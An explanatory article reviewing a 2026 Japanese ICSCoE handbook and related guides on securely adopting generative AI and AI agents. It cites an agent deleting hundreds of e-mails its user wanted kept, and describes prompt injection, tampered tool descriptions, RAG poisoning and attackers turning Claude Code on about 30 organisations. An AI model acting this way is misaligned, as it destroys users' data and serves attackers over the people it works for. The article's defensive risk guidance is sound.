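On 31 July 2026, ICSCoE released *生成AIおよびAIエージェントを安全に活用するための手引書* (2026), a handbook for people who buy, run or secure AI systems in their company. It covers AI agents, which MIC had left out of its technical guideline in March. Eleven trainees from the ninth class of ICSCoE's core training programme wrote and reviewed the handbook as a final project, with two of their instructors as mentors. The seventh class had produced a guideline on text-generating AI, *テキスト生成AIの導入・運用ガイドライン* (2024).

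Both documents have IPA's name on the cover, but the trainees state that the views are their own and do not represent IPA or ICSCoE. A company can therefore cite the handbook as the work of ICSCoE trainees, but not as IPA policy. The trainees also accept no liability. Each document expires two years after publication, so the 2024 guideline lapsed in July 2026 and the handbook runs until July 2028. The fifth class had already attached the same terms to a text on security and AI that IPA (2022) released in June 2022.

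### The 2024 guideline

The seventh class wanted to dispel what they called a vague anxiety about generative AI. They described adoption as a cycle of six stages: set the purpose, define the requirements, design and build, test and deploy, operate and evaluate, and improve. An organisation repeats the cycle, first for a small trial, then for the full launch, and later to add features such as RAG.

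The guideline calls for a risk assessment no later than the first requirements stage. Security staff list the risks to each asset, rate their likelihood and impact, and place them on a grid. In the trainees' example, which used five risks from OWASP's list, leaks of confidential information ranked highest, followed by hallucination (false statements by the model). The trainees based likelihood on whether a user or an attacker would cause the problem, which is only a rough guide to how often it happens.

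They recommended three layers of defence, much like those MIC later advised: checks on the user's prompt, limited privileges and standing instructions inside the system, and checks on the answer. They also advised that trained users still treat the checked answer with caution.

The trainees also tested two defences. With NeMo Guardrails, open-source software from NVIDIA, they blocked questions about politics and prompts meant to manipulate the model or make it run code. In a RAG system, they set access rights by the sensitivity of the documents, so a manager and an ordinary employee got different answers to the same question. One document store could therefore serve both groups, which saves the cost of building several. The trainees showed examples but no success rates, so a company cannot learn from these tests how often an attacker would get through.

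Between March and May 2024 they interviewed organisations that already used generative AI. All the organisations ranked leaks as the top risk, and many worried about hallucination. The organisations tended to consider prompt injection a low risk and were still working out how to deal with it. By 2026 the ninth class described it as the starting point for many kinds of harm. The difference is due to agents, which can send mail or delete files if they follow a hidden instruction, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer.

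### Company-wide rules and shadow AI

The 2026 handbook covers generative AI and AI agents together, because products such as ChatGPT and Gemini now combine the two. It excludes physical AI, such as robots and self-driving cars. It also excludes "covered models", which are so capable that only selected organisations may use them. The trainees give Claude Mythos as an example. Models of this kind prompted the Japanese government to review its AI law, but few readers have access to them, and the service can stop suddenly, as it did on 12 June 2026 when a US government order cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

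The trainees advise companies to appoint a chief AI officer, as DS-920 requires of ministries. This officer approves AI strategy and investment, reports to the board and should be able to shut down a dangerous system. Security and IT executives often have some of these powers already, so the company needs new rules only for the powers they lack. Each department names a contact person, who meets regularly with the officer's team.

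The company also needs a guideline for all staff. It can start with the essentials, such as which AI systems are approved, what data employees may enter and whom to call after an incident. The trainees recommend updating it about once a year, or at least after a serious incident, a new type of attack or a change in the law. They also suggest checking whether the company's cyber insurance covers losses from false AI output, since some policies exclude them.

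The trainees argue that over-strict rules can backfire by driving staff to shadow AI, the use of AI tools the company has not approved. Most employees who do this mean no harm. They need AI for their work and have no official alternative. If the company simply bans unapproved tools, employees stop reporting their use, and the company no longer knows where its data goes. Like IPA in its threat booklet, the trainees therefore recommend an approved service, clear rules and a way to request other tools. Network software can block unapproved services, but it is expensive to introduce and cannot control devices outside the company network. The trainees suggest blocking the plainly dangerous services first.

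The argument is plausible, but the handbook has no data to support it. In a January 2024 survey that the seventh class cited, the Japanese foundation JIPDEC found that 68.6% of companies that supplied generative AI had rules for it, compared with 9.0% of those where employees signed up for services themselves. Employees' use of their own accounts was therefore associated with missing rules rather than strict ones. An approved service would help whether rules were strict or missing.

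### From planning to disposal

The handbook divides the life of an AI system into planning, procurement, technical verification and design, preparation for launch, operation, and disposal. The department that wants the system leads the work until launch, and an AI administrator runs the system after that. Security staff approve the results of each phase before launch.

During planning, the department decides what the AI may do, rates the risks and lists its security requirements. It then examines the provider and the companies whose models or software the provider depends on, and writes the requirements into the contract. The contract is not enough by itself, because a provider's agreement not to train on the company's data has little effect if nobody changes the setting that allows training.

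Before launch, staff test the system with both normal requests and attempts at misuse, and rehearse their response to an incident. Once it is running, they reassess the risks regularly and whenever its users, data or purpose change. When they dispose of the system, they deal with conversation histories and access keys, which are easy to forget and can lead to leaks or unexpected bills.

### Seven harms and their ratings

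The trainees group the possible damage into seven harms and illustrate each with at least one case:

- **A. Leaked information:** Samsung employees entered secret source code into ChatGPT in 2023.
- **B. Actions beyond the system's authority:** an AI agent deleted hundreds of e-mails that its user wanted to keep.
- **C. Tampering with the system or its data:** researchers altered the descriptions of tools that an agent relied on and made it run commands of their choice.
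- **D. Outage:** a change of settings at Google caused errors in the Gemini service that companies build into their own systems.
- **E. Use of false or poor output:** a US court ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 after they submitted decisions that ChatGPT had invented.
- **F. Harm to third parties:** attackers tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attacking about 30 organisations.
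- **G. Excessive charges:** criminals used stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at their victims' expense, at an estimated cost of up to $46,000 a day.

Two of the cases fit poorly. The agent in B had permission to delete mail, so it did not exceed its authority in the technical sense. F refers to someone taking over a company's AI system and using it against others, but the attackers in the example used Claude Code as their own tool.

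A company rates the inherent risk of each harm, meaning the risk before any countermeasures. The handbook has 18 criteria in all, each with low, medium and high levels. The highest level on any criterion becomes the rating for that harm. The ratings cover only impact, whereas the 2024 guideline also included likelihood. The trainees dropped likelihood because a company can hardly estimate it during planning, before it knows the system's final design or defences.

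### Example: an agent that drafts replies to customers

Suppose an agent reads incoming mail, looks up customer records and drafts replies. These tasks settle some of the ratings, because the agent handles personal data and its drafts become answers to customers. The other inputs are assumptions:

- Only customer-service staff use the agent, and they send the replies themselves.
- Without restrictions, its accounts could also send mail and delete records.
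- Staff could answer by hand during an outage, and the company could tolerate one for up to a day.
- Each incoming message triggers a predictable number of model calls.

The comparison assumes that the chat tool has no access to other systems, and that one team uses it for ideas and rough notes and enters nothing more sensitive than internal documents. An asterisk marks each level for the agent that depends on an assumption.

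| Harm | Levels for the mail agent | Agent overall | Chat tool overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Leaked information | Sensitivity of data: high; range of users: low* | High | Medium |
| B. Actions beyond authority | Systems within reach: high; possible actions: high*; people affected: high | High | Low |
| C. Tampering | Effect on work: high; people affected: high; spread of altered data: medium* | High | Low |
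| D. Outage | Effect on work: medium*; people affected: high; tolerable downtime: medium* | High | Low |
| E. False or poor output | Effect on work: high; people affected: high | High | Low |
| F. Harm to third parties | Reach of an attack: high*; systems affected: high | High | Low |
| G. Excessive charges | Number of model calls: medium*; amount of data: medium; range of users: low* | Medium | Low |

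B and D are both rated high overall, but B is high on all three criteria, while D is high only because customers would wait longer for a reply. A delay that the company can tolerate gets the same overall rating as a leak of customer records. The trainees tell readers to rate every criterion even after finding a high one, and here the individual ratings are more useful than the overall one.

Some criteria are also hard to apply. Under E, the handbook gives e-mail drafts as an example of low impact and formal answers to customers as an example of high impact. This agent's drafts become formal answers, and the trainees warn against lowering a rating because of planned checks, so E is better rated high. For A and G, the range of users includes only staff, but anyone who knows the company's address can send text that the agent will read. If these senders count as users, G also rises to high.

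The chat tool is safer partly because of how the team uses it. If staff pasted customers' mail into it and sent out its answers, A and E would rise to high even though the tool had no connections to other systems. Cutting off those connections mainly protects against B and F.

### Countermeasures and what remains

The handbook has 17 countermeasures in three groups: ten technical requirements for the provider (T), five operational measures for the company (O) and two human controls (H). A suitable selection for the mail agent would be:

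| Harm | Countermeasures | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | Let the agent open only the sender's record (T-6, O-2); filter mail and drafts (T-4, O-1); have the provider agree to keep no data (T-1) | A forged sender address or an undetected instruction puts personal data in a draft |
| B | Allow the agent to read records and save drafts, but not to send or delete (T-6, O-2); have staff approve replies (H-1) | Misuse within these rights; mistakes in the permissions |
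| C | Give no write access to customer records (T-6, O-2); have the responsible department approve changes to them (H-2) | Staff copy wrong information into other systems |
| D | Limit use (T-8, O-3); prepare to answer by hand | The provider's service fails and replies are late |
| E | Have staff check the facts before sending (H-1, H-2) | Tired or inexperienced staff miss errors |
| F | Block outgoing mail from the agent (T-6, O-2); separate it from other company systems (O-4) | An attacker misuses a connection that the company allows |
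| G | Cap requests and spending (T-8, O-3); protect access keys (O-2) | Misuse below the cap; a flood of mail reaches the cap and stops the agent |

Logs (T-9, O-5) help with all seven harms, but mostly after something has gone wrong. The trainees suggest keeping details such as times and user names for a year and the full text for about three months. A company can also have a second AI system check every input, though this roughly doubles the usage fees.

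As with the internal RAG assistant, restricting access rights is the most effective measure. Separating instructions from data by technical means (T-2) would address the cause, but the trainees note that most models cannot yet do this well enough.

Much then depends on the employee who reads the draft. The trainees warn of "approval fatigue", in which people approve too many requests without reading them properly, and advise companies to require approval only for important actions, including replies to customers. When a company receives many customer messages, checking every reply therefore conflicts with the advice to limit approvals.

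The handbook has no scale for the risk that remains after countermeasures. Most countermeasures make a harm less likely, but the ratings measure only impact, so even a well-protected agent still rates high on A as long as it handles personal data. Managers must judge from written descriptions whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Evidence and judgement in the handbook

The evidence is strongest on the limits of technical defences. The trainees cite a 2025 conference paper in which every LLM tested failed to separate instructions from data reliably. Another study showed that a few malicious texts are enough to poison the knowledge in a RAG system, and that several defences were inadequate. The cases behind the seven harms include real incidents, disclosed flaws and researchers' demonstrations, so they show that these harms are possible but not how often they occur.

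The rating scale is based on the trainees' judgement. They checked their choice of harms against the security properties in an international standard, ISO/IEC 27000, but say they limited the handbook to points the group considered important after discussion. They call the levels general examples and encourage companies to adapt them. They report no trial in which different people rated the same system, and their chart matching countermeasures to harms does not show how much each countermeasure helps. The scale works well as a list of questions to ask before buying an agent, but it is a poor basis for comparing companies, since two careful assessors could disagree about G in the example above.

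### Security tips for AI users

Employees who only use AI have a much shorter guide, *AI利用者のためのセキュリティ豆知識* (2026), a set of slides that explains basic terms and gives five rules. IPA's Security Center and J-AISI published it in March 2026, though it is labelled the December 2025 edition. Eight outside experts and ten organisations helped review it.

The first rule is not to enter trade secrets into a cloud AI service. The operator receives whatever users type and may train future models on it, and such a model could in theory output the secret to someone else. Users can often prevent this training through the settings or by choosing a service whose terms rule it out.

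Another rule is to avoid mixing outside material, such as e-mail, with internal documents in a RAG system, because the outside material may contain indirect prompt injections. IPA and J-AISI advise limiting what the system can search. The mail agent cannot follow the rule completely, because it has to read strangers' mail alongside customer records. It can come closest by restricting each search to the sender's own record.

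The slides warn that their content may be out of date within months. One passage, written before Claude Mythos, is already outdated. It says AI can find common software flaws but not sophisticated, unexpected ones. Its advice to keep up ordinary security measures is still sound.
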